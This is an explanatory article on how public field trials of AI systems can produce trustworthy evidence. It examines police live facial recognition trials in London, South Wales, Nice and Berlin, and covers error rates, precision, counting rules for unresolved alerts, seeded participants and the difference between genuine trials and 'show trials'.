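# Designing public field trials of AI systems that produce trustworthy evidence

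## What is a public field trial, and what can it show?

A field trial of an AI system is a time-limited test in the place where people would use the system, among people who are not all volunteers. Car companies run driverless vehicles on city streets, clinics try out software that reads screening images, and police forces use facial recognition cameras on crowds of shoppers. Whoever runs the trial normally has a decision to make afterwards, such as whether to buy the system or use it more widely. The trial should provide evidence for that decision, but some trials mostly put the technology on display.

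Police trials of live facial recognition illustrate the difference well, because outside researchers have examined several of them closely. This software compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted faces in real time. London's police began trials in 2016, and South Wales, Berlin and Nice had followed by 2019. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using the technology, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. British Transport Police, the force for the railways, started another pilot in February 2026.

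### Stored data, staged tests and live use

ISO and IEC, which write international technical standards, define three kinds of biometric test in *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021). A *technology evaluation* runs an algorithm offline on a stored collection of images or video. A *scenario evaluation* measures a whole system, camera included, in a simulated version of its intended use, with a recruited test crew. An *operational evaluation* measures the system in its real setting, with the population it is meant for. (The term *operational trial* is narrower and means a field trial in which somebody acts on the system's outputs, for example by stopping real suspects.) According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2007), the large majority of biometric tests are technology or scenario evaluations, which don't involve live use.

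Researchers can learn a lot from stored data. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a newer algorithm on video recorded in 2022 on busy streets in London and Cardiff, with 401 recruited people walking through the crowd. Staff at the laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, knew who the recruits were and when they had passed, so they could count misses as well as hits. They had already used the footage to test a competing product, and they could rerun it at different settings, which they couldn't do with a live crowd.

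The footage has limits. The software recognised the recruits on 93% of passes during one day at Piccadilly Circus and on 84% during one day in Oxford Street, a gap slightly wider than the one between demographic groups. All five recording days were bright and sunny, so the software wasn't tested in rain or on winter evenings. No police officer had to respond to any of the alerts.

Collections of still portraits are even less like street footage. In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) criticise the benchmark of the US standards institute NIST, on which the best algorithms reach accuracy as high as 99.95%. Its images are mostly police mugshots, with 14% from service-desk webcams, whereas street footage includes sunglasses, motion blur, bad weather and faces turned away. They also object that its pool of 12 million faces is small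 compared with the hundreds of millions that some systems search. The objection about image quality applies to live police use, but the one about pool size matters little there because a watchlist typically holds hundreds or thousands of faces.

A staged test restores the camera and the people walking in front of it. The experimenters still know every right answer, and they can arrange the conditions they care about, such as low sun behind the walkers. But the volunteers know what the test is for. The operational evaluation part of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2012) warns that results will probably differ from those in ordinary operation if the test crew receives special instructions.

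Live use removes the artificiality, but experimenters then usually lack the ground truth they need, meaning knowledge of the right answer obtained independently of the system. They can count how many people the system identified, but they cannot count the wanted people it missed unless they add a separate way of knowing who walked through. Live operation also does not guarantee the conditions of interest. If the sun never shines into the lens during the trial, the trial cannot show how glare affects the system. Live use does let experimenters observe how staff run the equipment, how the public get used to it or avoid it, and how both groups' behaviour changes over the months. For this reason, ISO/IEC counts operational testing as partly social science.

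### From the camera to the police stop

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets out the steps of a deployment in the railway pilot. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, defines the terms. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. A senior officer authorises the deployment. The force selects a watchlist, the set of face images that the system will search, and puts up signs.
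2. People walk through the "zone of recognition", the space in which the camera captures faces sharply enough. It is smaller than the camera's full view, so the system never properly examines some of the faces on the screen.
3. The software finds each face in the video and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. Every algorithm has its own kind of template, and a force that changes its software must make new ones from the original photographs.
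4. The software compares this template with those on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score.
5. If a score exceeds the threshold, a value that the operators can set, the system issues an alert and displays the two images together.
6. An operator or a nearby officer looks at the pair, considers the lighting and the system's known weaknesses, and decides whether to do anything. The College calls this adjudication.
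7. An officer may then approach the person and try to establish who they are. An arrest may follow, or an apology.

The police choose the threshold, so the software has no single accuracy figure. From the sixth step onwards, the trial tests people as well as software. The railway policy forbids any action on an alert alone, so a hasty operator and a careful one could produce quite different numbers of wrongful stops with identical software.

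### Two error rates, and why they mislead

Testers describe the software's accuracy with two rates. Both count passes through the zone, since one person may walk by several times. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) concerns people on the watchlist:

$$\text{TPIR} = \frac{\text{passes by people on the watchlist that produce a correct alert}}{\text{all passes by people on the watchlist}}$$

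The false positive identification rate (FPIR) concerns everybody else:

$$\text{FPIR} = \frac{\text{passes by people not on the watchlist that produce an alert}}{\text{all passes by people not on the watchlist}}$$

An officer who has just received an alert wants to know something different, namely how likely it is to be right. That is the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct alerts}}{\text{all alerts}}$$

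Suppose that 10,000 people each walk past a camera once, and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system flags 80% of the people on the watchlist (the TPIR) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (the FPIR). It therefore issues 8 correct alerts, misses 2 people, and issues about 10 false alerts among the other 9,990 passers-by. Of the 18 alerts, 8 are correct, so the precision is about 44%. A press officer could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1% while a critic said, also truthfully, that more than half of the alerts were wrong, because the first figure is a share of the people not on the watchlist and the second is a share of the alerts.

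Precision also depends on who happens to be in the street. With the same software, the same threshold and the same 10,000 passers-by:

| Passers-by on the watchlist | Expected correct alerts | Expected false alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 80 | 9.9 | 89% |

A police force that sends its facial recognition van to places where wanted people gather will report higher precision than one that parks it at random, even though the algorithm is no better at recognising faces.

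The threshold moves both error rates at once. Raising it suppresses false alerts and loses some correct ones. The National Physical Laboratory measured this exchange with an unusually large watchlist of 180,000 images, then calculated what to expect from a list of 18,000:

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR with 180,000 images | FPIR expected with 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
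| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | no false alerts | below 1 in 20,000 |

The last column assumes that false alerts are proportional to watchlist size. Each extra face on the watchlist is another chance of an accidental resemblance, so as long as the FPIR is small, a list one-tenth as long should produce a tenth of the false alerts. With 1,800 images, the expected rate at threshold 55 falls to 1 in 57,000. An FPIR is therefore close to meaningless without its threshold and watchlist size. The small rates are also uncertain, because both FPIR figures for threshold 55 are based on only seven false alerts.

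The laboratory reports that College of Policing guidance suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 for most operations, which is the rate in the worked example. London's Metropolitan Police did far better in live use in 2024–25. According to POST, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts were true, a precision above 99%. The force put its false alert rate at 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. It had ten false alerts, whereas a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about 3,000. (The College divides false alerts by all passers-by, including those on the watchlist, but they are so few that the difference is negligible.) These are good results, but they don't include a TPIR, so the precision and false alert rate would be the same even if half of the wanted people who walked past had gone unnoticed.

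### What a good score leaves open

Even a complete set of error rates shows only whether the software performs its task. A police force also needs to know whether the software helps it achieve its aim, and citizens may ask whether they are better off. In *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, the legal scholars Yeung and Li (2025) call success at the task "functional performance" and usefulness to the organisation "operational effectiveness", and they stress that the first does not necessarily lead to the second.

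A correct facial recognition alert helps only if an officer can find the person in a moving crowd and has lawful grounds to detain them. Trials can make this look easier than it would be in ordinary use. In London and South Wales, large numbers of officers stood ready near the cameras, as they would not on an ordinary shift. Whether the system serves the public also depends on the crimes that arrests prevent, the money and officers' time it uses, the distress of people stopped by mistake, and the scanning of everyone else. The ISO/IEC standard expressly excludes cost and benefit, user acceptance and compliance with privacy rules, so a test can meet it in full without showing whether the system is worth having.

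Medicine has separated these questions for decades. In 2020, the statistician David Spiegelhalter compared the evaluation of algorithms to the phases of drug testing, a comparison Yeung and Li also use. He found that nearly all published work on medical and policing algorithms measured accuracy on digital datasets. A few studies compared the algorithm with human experts, and very few checked whether it did more good than harm in practice.

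To check that, a trial needs a comparison group of similar people, places or times without the system, which shows what would have happened anyway. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from its 2024–25 alerts. Officers might have found some of those people anyway by knocking on their doors, and we can't tell how many from the total alone.

The comparison is reliable only if the two groups are similar apart from the system. If commanders send the camera van out on the busiest days, those days will differ from the rest in many ways besides the van. A randomised trial uses chance to decide who or what gets the system, for example by a coin toss for each day. Over enough tosses, busy and quiet days spread roughly evenly across both groups, and statisticians can work out how large a difference luck alone might produce.

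The third device is a protocol, a document written before the trial that fixes its question, measures, analysis and criteria for success. It costs almost nothing to write. Any trial produces dozens of numbers, and a sponsor who chooses among them afterwards will find a pleasing one. The imaginary street above, for example, produced both "0.1%" and "44%". Yeung and Li report that the German interior ministry did not define the "efficiency" that its trial at a Berlin railway station was to test, and later declared the trial a success.

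### Responsible trials and show trials

A protocol is part of what Yeung and Li mean by *epistemic responsibility*, the first of three requirements they place on any test of AI among the public. The organisers must design the test to produce sound knowledge. They must write down its purpose and threshold for success in advance, and choose conditions that suit the purpose. Yeung and Li cite Volkswagen as a warning. Its diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution for its duration, so the laboratory readings were real but did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

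*Ethical responsibility* means protecting people from the test itself. The danger can be physical, as when a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already knocked down, and dragged the person 20 feet. Researchers normally address such risks by obtaining informed consent, which is hard to get from a crowd. *Legal responsibility* means complying with existing law, in this case mainly on privacy, data protection and discrimination. Volunteers can consent to a search for their faces, but a police force looking for real suspects needs some other legal basis, which Yeung and Li argue it should settle before the cameras go up. They offer the three requirements as guidance for the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act has to specify what a plan for real-world testing of high-risk systems must contain.

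Yeung and Li worry that without such rules, trials will become "show trials", public performances that make an invasive technology look legitimate. They draw on the sociologist Trevor Pinch, who observed that many tests have an audience and an expected outcome, like a rock band's sound check, so an element of performance doesn't prove bad faith. Yeung and Li infer the motive largely from what followed, above all in London, where the police moved to permanent use in January 2020 without referring to the trial findings. This is circumstantial evidence of intent. It is more useful to check whether the sponsor wrote down beforehand any result that would count as failure, since that doesn't require guessing at motives.

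Live use can reveal things that laboratory tests cannot, as Yeung and Li acknowledge, such as whether officers reach the right person in time and how a crowd behaves around a camera van. Early trials may also be meant for learning, and it is unfair to judge those as failed proofs, because a team that does not yet know where to mount the camera can hardly set a sensible success criterion for arrests. ISO/IEC's legitimate goals for operational testing include adjusting a system's settings, discovering environmental factors that affect it, and collecting data from a pilot.

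The argument holds if the sponsor claims no more than it allows. A police force may spend a month changing thresholds and watchlists, but the pooled figures from that month do not describe any single system, so the force has to measure the final configuration separately before calling it effective. An exploratory trial can also have a protocol that states what the team wants to find out and what it will change in response. The ethical and legal requirements apply from the first day, because an officer can stop the wrong person during an exploratory trial too.

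## Why were the first police facial recognition trials criticised?

The Metropolitan Police deployed live facial recognition cameras ten times between August 2016 and February 2019, at sites including the Notting Hill Carnival, the Remembrance Sunday parade in Whitehall and, on a visit to another force, the docks in Hull. The watchlists contained real suspects, and officers stopped people in the street, so these were operational trials. The fullest outside account is *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* by Fussey and Murray (2019), a sociologist and a human rights lawyer at the University of Essex. They observed the last six deployments, mostly from the control room where operators judged the alerts.

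### A trial and a police operation at once

The Metropolitan Police decided in 2016 to try the technology "with a view to evaluating it", according to Nelson's *Metropolitan Police Service Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018). The force wrote a methodology for testing how well the software performed in live use, what affected its performance and which useful functions it lacked. It also wanted to know whether facial recognition was an effective policing tactic, but Fussey and Murray found no plan for testing this. Other police documents listed aims such as disrupting crime and reassuring the public, but included no way to measure either. Planners cited "community impact assessments" as evidence of reassurance, but these consisted of police statistics and general intelligence about the area, and nobody had asked residents about the cameras.

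Some of the aims also conflicted. Officers at the Stratford briefings heard that the cameras would detect wanted people, deter offenders and push crime elsewhere. Successful detection would lead to many arrests, but successful deterrence could mean none, because offenders had stayed away. Officers who knew Stratford well told the researchers that the cameras had deterred crime at one of the two deployments there, neither of which produced a correct alert. They may have been right, but nobody can establish deterrence from one day, and if a force counts both many arrests and none as success, no result would count as failure.

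The Independent reported in *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm* that the force had committed to at least ten trials before a full evaluation. But Fussey and Murray found no clear markers of success for the policing aims. Policing took priority over research when the two competed for staff. The first Romford deployment ended early, at about half past four, because too many officers were away dealing with arrests.

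The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises the mayor, argued in 2018 that the force could first have measured error rates in a simulation with people who had agreed to take part. The force did not hold a volunteers-only trial until April 2019, after the ten deployments had ended. Its evaluators told Fussey and Murray that they had learned little of use to policing from the artificial setting. An artificial setting does limit what a trial can show about officers' behaviour, but a team can still count false alerts among volunteers without stopping anyone in the street.

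Paul Wiles, then the government's Biometrics Commissioner, thought the police used the word "trial" differently from him. He told MPs in March 2019 that they regarded a trial "as something you try before you use it operationally", whereas he expected a trial to end in a decision based on the evidence. He added that the London work had started somewhat haphazardly and had improved once the force brought in outside help.

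### What happened to 42 alerts

The software issued 46 alerts in the six deployments that Fussey and Murray observed. They left out three that came during set-up, before the street teams were ready, and one that repeated an earlier alert for the same person. Their alert-by-alert tables show what became of the other 42:

| Deployment | Watchlist | Alerts | Rejected by officers | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
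|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 489 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 2,401 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 1,996 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers judged 16 alerts not credible and took no action. They tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, lost four and checked the identity of 22. The match was wrong for 14 of those 22 people and right for eight.

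Two of the eight correct alerts relied on outdated watchlist entries. One was for a 15-year-old boy in Romford who should no longer have been on the watchlist because the courts had already dealt with his case. The other was for someone in Soho listed for serious violence. That case was also closed, and officers made the arrest for a lesser offence, malicious communications. The police had compiled the Soho watchlist nearly two weeks earlier, although they had committed in their data protection assessment to a review within two days of each deployment. That left six of the 42 alerts that led to the kind of arrest the police had built the list for.

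The operators were supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but they accepted all of the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. At briefings, officers were told never to rely on an alert alone, but also that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". The operators rejected alerts more often from the third observed deployment onwards, though when opinion in the van was split, it became the practice to stop the person.

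Officers could also doubt correct matches. In three of the eight correct cases, an officer who compared the images thought the software was wrong or was beginning to think so. In Soho, one officer ran out of the van to make the stop while colleagues were deciding that the two faces differed too much in age. In Romford, the control room rejected an alert, but a street team with a handheld device stopped the person anyway. One arresting officer looked at the footage afterwards and immediately said the match was false, although an identity check had confirmed it. Because officers could wrongly reject a match, Fussey and Murray refused to count the 16 rejected alerts as errors, even though some were obvious errors, such as two that paired people of different sexes.

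The similarity scores suggest that the force could have tried a higher threshold for alerts. All observed deployments used the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.55. Of the eight correct alerts, six scored above 0.60, but none of the nine wrongful stops in Soho and Romford did. The tables give no scores for Stratford. Raising the threshold to about 0.60 would have cut the 37 alerts in Soho and Romford to seven, of which six were correct and operators had rejected one. It would also have lost two correct identifications. This threshold fits the data so well partly because it was chosen with hindsight, so the force would have needed another deployment to test it.

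### One in a thousand, or 81%?

Only eight of the 42 alerts were verifiably correct, and the press overstated what the other 34 (81%) showed. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrote that four out of five people identified as possible suspects were innocent, and the headline of Good Morning America's *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* made the same claim. But nobody had checked the identity of 20 of those 34 people. Only the 14 wrongful stops are proven errors, so the true share of false alerts lies between 33% and 81%. It is probably near the top of that range, given how poor some of the rejected matches were. "Innocent" is also the wrong word for people the software mistook for someone else, since one of the 14 was wanted for another offence and officers arrested them for it.

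The police gave a much lower figure. When the force announced permanent use in January 2020, its senior technologist, Johanna Morley, said that only one face in 1,000 set off a false alert, DIGIT reported. Her figure is a share of everyone who walked past, while the 81% is a share of the alerts, so both can be true, like the 0.1% and the 44% in the imaginary street. For example, if all 34 doubtful alerts were false and the cameras had scanned 34,000 faces, her rate would be right.

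Morley's figure is hard to check because it depends on how many faces the cameras scanned, and the published numbers don't agree. Yeung and Li put the total at about 18,260 for all ten deployments. Those deployments produced 150 alerts, and officers confirmed ten as correct. If the rest were false, the rate would be about one false alert per 130 faces. But Fussey and Murray remark that such cameras normally scan many thousands of faces an hour, and the second Stratford deployment alone lasted ten hours. Either the total is much too low, or Morley's rate covers only some of the deployments. A police force can avoid this confusion by publishing the threshold and the number of faces scanned, alerts and confirmed matches for each day.

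### What the police concluded

In 2020, the Metropolitan Police published its own evaluation, produced with the National Physical Laboratory. Each deployment had technical objectives based on lessons from earlier ones, and the evaluation reported nine arrests. Eight of them came in the last four deployments, when the watchlists were longest. The evaluators attributed much of this increase to the growth of the watchlists from around 250 people to more than 2,000. They concluded that the technology would help the force "stop dangerous people and make London safer", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*.

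The trials are poor evidence that a longer watchlist leads to more arrests. The effect is plausible, since there are more wanted people to find, but much else changed at the same time. The force installed a newer algorithm before Remembrance Sunday in 2017 and better cameras before Romford. It tightened the watchlist criteria after Stratford, where officers had spoken of "missing and wanted people" and of offences of "local interest". From Soho onwards the list was meant for people wanted in connection with violence. The operators also became more sceptical, and the locations ranged from a shopping centre to a pre-Christmas crowd in Leicester Square.

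The number of alerts also did not closely follow the length of the watchlist. In Soho, the software issued five alerts on one day and nine on the next, with the same 2,226 entries. In Romford, the list shrank by a sixth between the two visits, but alerts rose from 10 to 16. To isolate the effect of watchlist size, the force would have had to run short and long lists at the same place, with the same equipment, on several comparable days.

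The handheld devices went mostly unused in Stratford and Soho because of technical faults. They worked by the second Romford deployment, where street officers used them to make the decisive choice at least five times, twice correctly and three times wrongly. The devices did not apply the 0.55 threshold, so officers could see weaker candidates that would not have set off an alert in the control room. The trial was in effect testing two systems with different rules, but it combined their results in one set of totals.

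The first four deployments produced 104 alerts, 96 of them during one weekend at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. At most two of the ten confirmed matches came from this period, since Fussey and Murray observed the other eight at later deployments. That agrees with the 98% share of false alerts that The Independent had reported for the force's software. The later deployments did much better, but the algorithm, the cameras and the watchlists had all changed, and the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

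The evaluators based their conclusion about safety largely on the arrests, which are weak evidence for it. Fussey and Murray's tables for the last four deployments also list eight arrests, but one of them followed a false alert, when the person stopped in Soho happened to be wanted for something else. That arrest isn't evidence that the software works, because stopping people at random would also eventually find someone with an outstanding warrant.

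The trials included no comparison with what the same officers could have achieved by other means, although preparing the watchlists alone took a lot of work. Officers copied records by hand from several databases that didn't work together, and sometimes had to take screenshots of custody photographs and crop them. At Stratford, officers running a separate "knife arch", a walk-through weapons detector, found two people with weapons and arrested them, while facial recognition led to no arrests. One day at one shopping centre doesn't show that detectors work better than cameras, but it does show why the number of arrests needs to be compared with what other methods achieve.

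### Were the misses counted?

According to DIGIT, the police also said that the cameras had identified 70% of suspects. This figure cannot refer to real suspects, because nobody knew how many of them had walked past unnoticed. Yeung and Li therefore objected that operational trials could not measure misses, known technically as false negatives. According to Computer Weekly, they also observed that the evaluation did not mention false negatives.

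Fussey and Murray report that, besides the list of real suspects, the police loaded a "blue list" with the faces of officers, technical staff and others involved in the trial, and used it to monitor the system. Yeung and Li seem to have overlooked this. The people on the blue list were seeded participants, so evaluators who knew when one of them had walked through the zone of recognition could see whether an alert followed. The 70% figure most likely comes from these participants.

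So the force could estimate a true positive identification rate only for its own staff, who knew about the cameras and had no reason to hide from them. A wanted person might wear a hood or look at the ground, and their watchlist photograph might be an old custody picture. Describing the result as "70% of suspects" applied a rate measured on cooperative staff to people trying to avoid arrest.

### South Wales: pictures, algorithms and crime

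South Wales Police began its trials in 2017 and had carried out 69 deployments by 2020, at football and rugby matches, concerts, royal visits and a peaceful protest against the arms trade. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, paid most of the cost of the first phase on condition that the force commission an independent evaluation. Bethan Davies, Martin Innes and Andrew Dawson of Cardiff University published it in 2018. This was a better start than London's, where outside researchers arrived after the fourth deployment, but the South Wales trials had an even vaguer purpose. The force wanted to test the technology's "overall utility" but didn't say what would count as useful.

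South Wales Police's first large deployment, around the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false, according to the force's figures. The force blamed the poor quality of many watchlist photographs. The Cardiff researchers tested this explanation in a separate controlled field trial of image quality. The results led the police to change the composition of their watchlists, which had included low-quality pictures from social media. This trial is the most useful piece of design in the South Wales programme because the researchers varied the suspected cause instead of waiting to see whether results improved at the next match.

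In South Wales, as in London, several things changed at once. The police force replaced its original algorithm with a newer version from the same supplier, NEC, and the share of correct alerts rose. But the force was also changing its watchlists, and the events drew different crowds. The researchers concluded that the size and composition of the watchlist seemed to matter, but could not identify how or why.

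Their way of counting errors also made the results hard to compare with London's. They counted an alert as a true positive if the operator accepted it and a false positive if the operator rejected it. Fussey and Murray applied this rule to their 42 London alerts, of which operators had rejected 16, and got a false positive rate of 38%. The rule would count all 26 accepted alerts as true positives, including the 14 that ended with officers stopping the wrong person. It is convenient because it requires no identity check, and some such shortcut was probably unavoidable for an algorithm that produced thousands of alerts in a few days. But it only measures how often the operator agreed with the software, and a resemblance that triggers a false alert may also mislead the operator.

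Live use revealed practical problems that no test on stored images would have shown. At Wales's rugby internationals, operators struggled to describe a suspect over the radio because so many people were wearing red jerseys. Operators in London had the same difficulty in Romford, where they were looking for someone in a black coat with a fur hood on the coldest day of the winter. This is good evidence for a force deciding whether to buy handheld devices that display the suspect's face, and it doesn't depend on a precise error rate.

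South Wales Police had also said it wanted to learn whether the cameras prevented crime, but the Cardiff researchers could not quantify any such effect. The force timed its deployments to big events, so ordinary days could not serve as a baseline. It kept using the technology, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that its deployments had been unlawful.

### Three days in Nice

The city of Nice held a much smaller trial over three days at its carnival in February 2019, using six cameras at four neighbouring entrance gates. Unlike the British forces, the organisers searched only for the faces of volunteers, who acted out scenarios such as a lost child, a vulnerable person or somebody wanted by the police. Other visitors could choose an entrance without facial recognition. A company supplied the software for free to test its algorithms.

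This design avoids several of the faults of the London trials. Nobody risked arrest because of a bad match, and the organisers knew whom the system should recognise, so they could count misses. They also tested some hard cases, with one volunteer wearing a disguise and another submitting a 40-year-old photograph.

Only eight people supplied photographs, so each of the difficult conditions seems to have been tested on one face. Recognising one disguised person once does not show how often disguises would defeat the software. Eight people are also far too few to compare men with women, or older people with younger ones. At the gates, visitors walked past the cameras in a fairly orderly stream on their way to a bag search, so the results would not carry over to an open square.

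The city nevertheless declared the trial a success and announced plans for tests lasting six months to a year. The stated aim in the city's report was to test the technology's relevance to citizens' well-being and safety. Because actors played the lost children, the trial couldn't show how often real children go missing at the carnival, or whether stewards would find them as quickly without the software. The claim of success would have been easy to defend if the stated aim had been a rehearsal.

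### How the police answered

The Metropolitan Police attacked the Essex findings when they came out, as Thompson reported. It had received a draft earlier but declined to use its right of reply. The two sides had already agreed on the statistics, so they mostly disagreed about what the statistics meant. By January 2020 the force was calling facial recognition "a tried-and-tested technology" in an announcement quoted by DIGIT.

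Five years later the force was more modest. In response to Yeung and Li's criticism, a spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the "early operational testing of LFR [live facial recognition] in 2016 to 2020 was limited", and that the force had therefore commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to do independent tests. South Wales Police similarly said that the laboratory had done its testing independently.

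The later tests do answer the criticism of the software. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* reports that, at a threshold of 0.6 or higher, a newer algorithm recognised 89% of the people it was supposed to find and wrongly flagged 0.017% of the others. This is about one false alert for every 5,900 passes, roughly a sixth of the rate Morley had quoted. Live results have improved too, with ten false alerts in 2024–25. The Stratford results, in which the software misidentified five people out of five, therefore don't indicate how today's system performs.

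These tests did not address whether deployments reduce crime. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley said that the technology "works" and cited more than 2,100 arrests. That is over 200 times the total from the early trials, but neither this figure nor the 962 arrests of 2024–25 comes with a comparison group.

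## How can a trial tell correct results from errors?

Police officers can check a facial recognition alert by stopping the person and establishing who they are, but this gives ground truth only about the people they stop. They won't stop a wanted person if the software fails to recognise them or the operator wrongly dismisses the alert. Some people also leave before officers can reach them. According to EUCPN's *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, a European crime prevention network's account of an earlier German police trial, a person in a public place can get so far away within one minute that officers may not find them again.

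Live results therefore have gaps, and a police force has to decide how to count them. Essex Police, which has used live facial recognition regularly since 2024, reports 145 alerts from the 16 deployments set out on its website. It counts all 145 as "positive" and none as incorrect, but lists only 118 "positive interventions", which appear to be stops that confirmed the match. It does not explain the difference of 27. Some may have been repeat alerts for one person. In other cases, the operator may have doubted the match or the person may have got away.

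The force's definitions allow this because an alert becomes a false positive only when the operator or an officer determines that the person is someone else, so an unresolved alert is not counted as false. The force also lists one "incorrect intervention" on a day with no incorrect alerts, perhaps because officers stopped the wrong person after a correct alert. On these figures, the precision is between 81% and 100%, and Essex Police reports 100%. Newspapers, by contrast, counted every unresolved alert among the 42 in London as false.

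### Counting rules for unresolved alerts

A trial team can avoid both habits by writing its counting rules into the protocol, before anyone knows which rule would flatter the system. A workable set might look like this:

| What happened | How to count the alert |
|---|---|
| An identity check confirmed the match | Correct |
| An identity check showed that it was someone else | False |
| The operator dismissed the alert and nobody stopped the person | Unresolved |
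| Officers lost the person, or chose not to stop them | Unresolved |
| The match was right but the watchlist entry was out of date | Correct for the software, and a separate watchlist error |
| The same pass set off two alerts | One alert |
| The alert came during set-up | Excluded, if the team had announced a starting time |

The team then publishes the precision twice, once counting all the unresolved alerts as false and once counting them all as correct. For the London alerts, this gives 19% and 67%. This range is unhelpfully wide, but it reflects what the police knew and shows that the next trial needs more people on the street to follow up alerts.

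A panel of reviewers looking at the pictures can safely settle only the obvious cases among the dismissed alerts, such as a match between a man and a woman. In less obvious cases, its verdict would be another opinion about two similar faces, and officers in London have doubted matches that an identity check then confirmed. The team can publish the panel's opinions separately, as long as it doesn't call them ground truth.

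Operators should also record their verdict before the street team makes contact. Otherwise they may remember doubting every match that turned out to be wrong, and nobody can tell how much their judgement added to the software's.

### People whom the evaluators know

Counting rules don't help with misses, because a miss produces no alert to classify. To measure misses, a trial needs seeded participants, like the staff on London's "blue list". In its policy on the technology, Essex Police (2026) calls the TPIR measured this way the "True Recognition Rate".

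Somebody has to log each time a participant walks by, without relying on the facial recognition software. If alerts were the only record of these passes, evaluators would again count the hits and overlook the misses. The log also needs to show that the participant went through the zone of recognition, because the software could not have recognised someone who took the other pavement.

### A year at Berlin Südkreuz

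The German federal police ran the longest such test, comparing three commercial products on existing surveillance cameras at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station from August 2017 to July 2018. Any adult who used the station regularly could volunteer, and 312 people took part in the first six months and 201 in the second. *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz*, the German federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, reports that only eight of the first group worked for the federal police. The volunteers carried transponders, small radio tags that showed the evaluators when they were near the cameras.

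Using tagged volunteers was a big improvement on using a watchlist of real suspects. The volunteers passed the cameras on their normal commutes, in both winter coats and summer clothes, and a wrong alert had no consequences for anyone. The tags produced about 41,000 records in the first phase.

The police published their final report in October 2018. MPs from the Left party then put 26 questions to the government, whose reply appeared as the Bundesregierung's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). The MPs' introduction quotes these results:

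| Phase and system | Hit rate (TPIR) | False alert rate (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, average single product | 68.5% | not quoted |
| First phase, three products combined | 76.7% | 0.67% |
| Second phase, alert if any product finds a match | over 80% | 0.34% |
| Second phase, alert only if all three agree | about two-thirds | 0.00018% |

The test cameras captured about 26,000 people a day. At that volume, an "any product" rule with an FPIR of 0.34% would produce nearly 90 false alerts a day, while the "all three" rule would produce about one every three weeks. The police therefore have to quote both rates for the same rule.

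The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, said the police had deliberately embellished the results. Endstation's *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018), a statement by local campaigners, called it a conjuring trick to turn three poor systems into one good one. Combining products is a legitimate design if the police intend to buy and run all three. But the government had no estimate of what that would cost, and the final report declared two of the products suitable for police use on their own. Anyone considering one of those two products needs that product's own two rates, which the combined 76.7% does not provide.

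Combining the products also helped surprisingly little. If the products had missed people independently, at least one of the three would have recognised a volunteer on about 97% of passes in the first phase. If the combined system used the "any product" rule in that phase, the products must often have failed on the same passes. The volunteer was probably looking down or away on those passes, and adding a second or third product helps little when no camera has a good view of the face.

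### What the second phase in Berlin tested

The hit rate rose in the second phase, which was meant to be harder. Instead of good portraits, the police loaded several pictures of each volunteer taken from surveillance video, to imitate the poor photographs they often have of suspects.

The MPs pointed out that the watchlist pictures came from Südkreuz's own video system, so the software was looking for people in the same place where their pictures had been taken. The government replied that it saw no effect on the result because the railway used similar equipment at other stations. This addresses the make of camera but not the lighting and camera angles at Südkreuz, which might well have been the same in the watchlist pictures and the live video. The season and the group of volunteers had also changed. The police could have separated these causes by searching for the same volunteers on the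 same days with two watchlists, one of station pictures and one of pictures from elsewhere.

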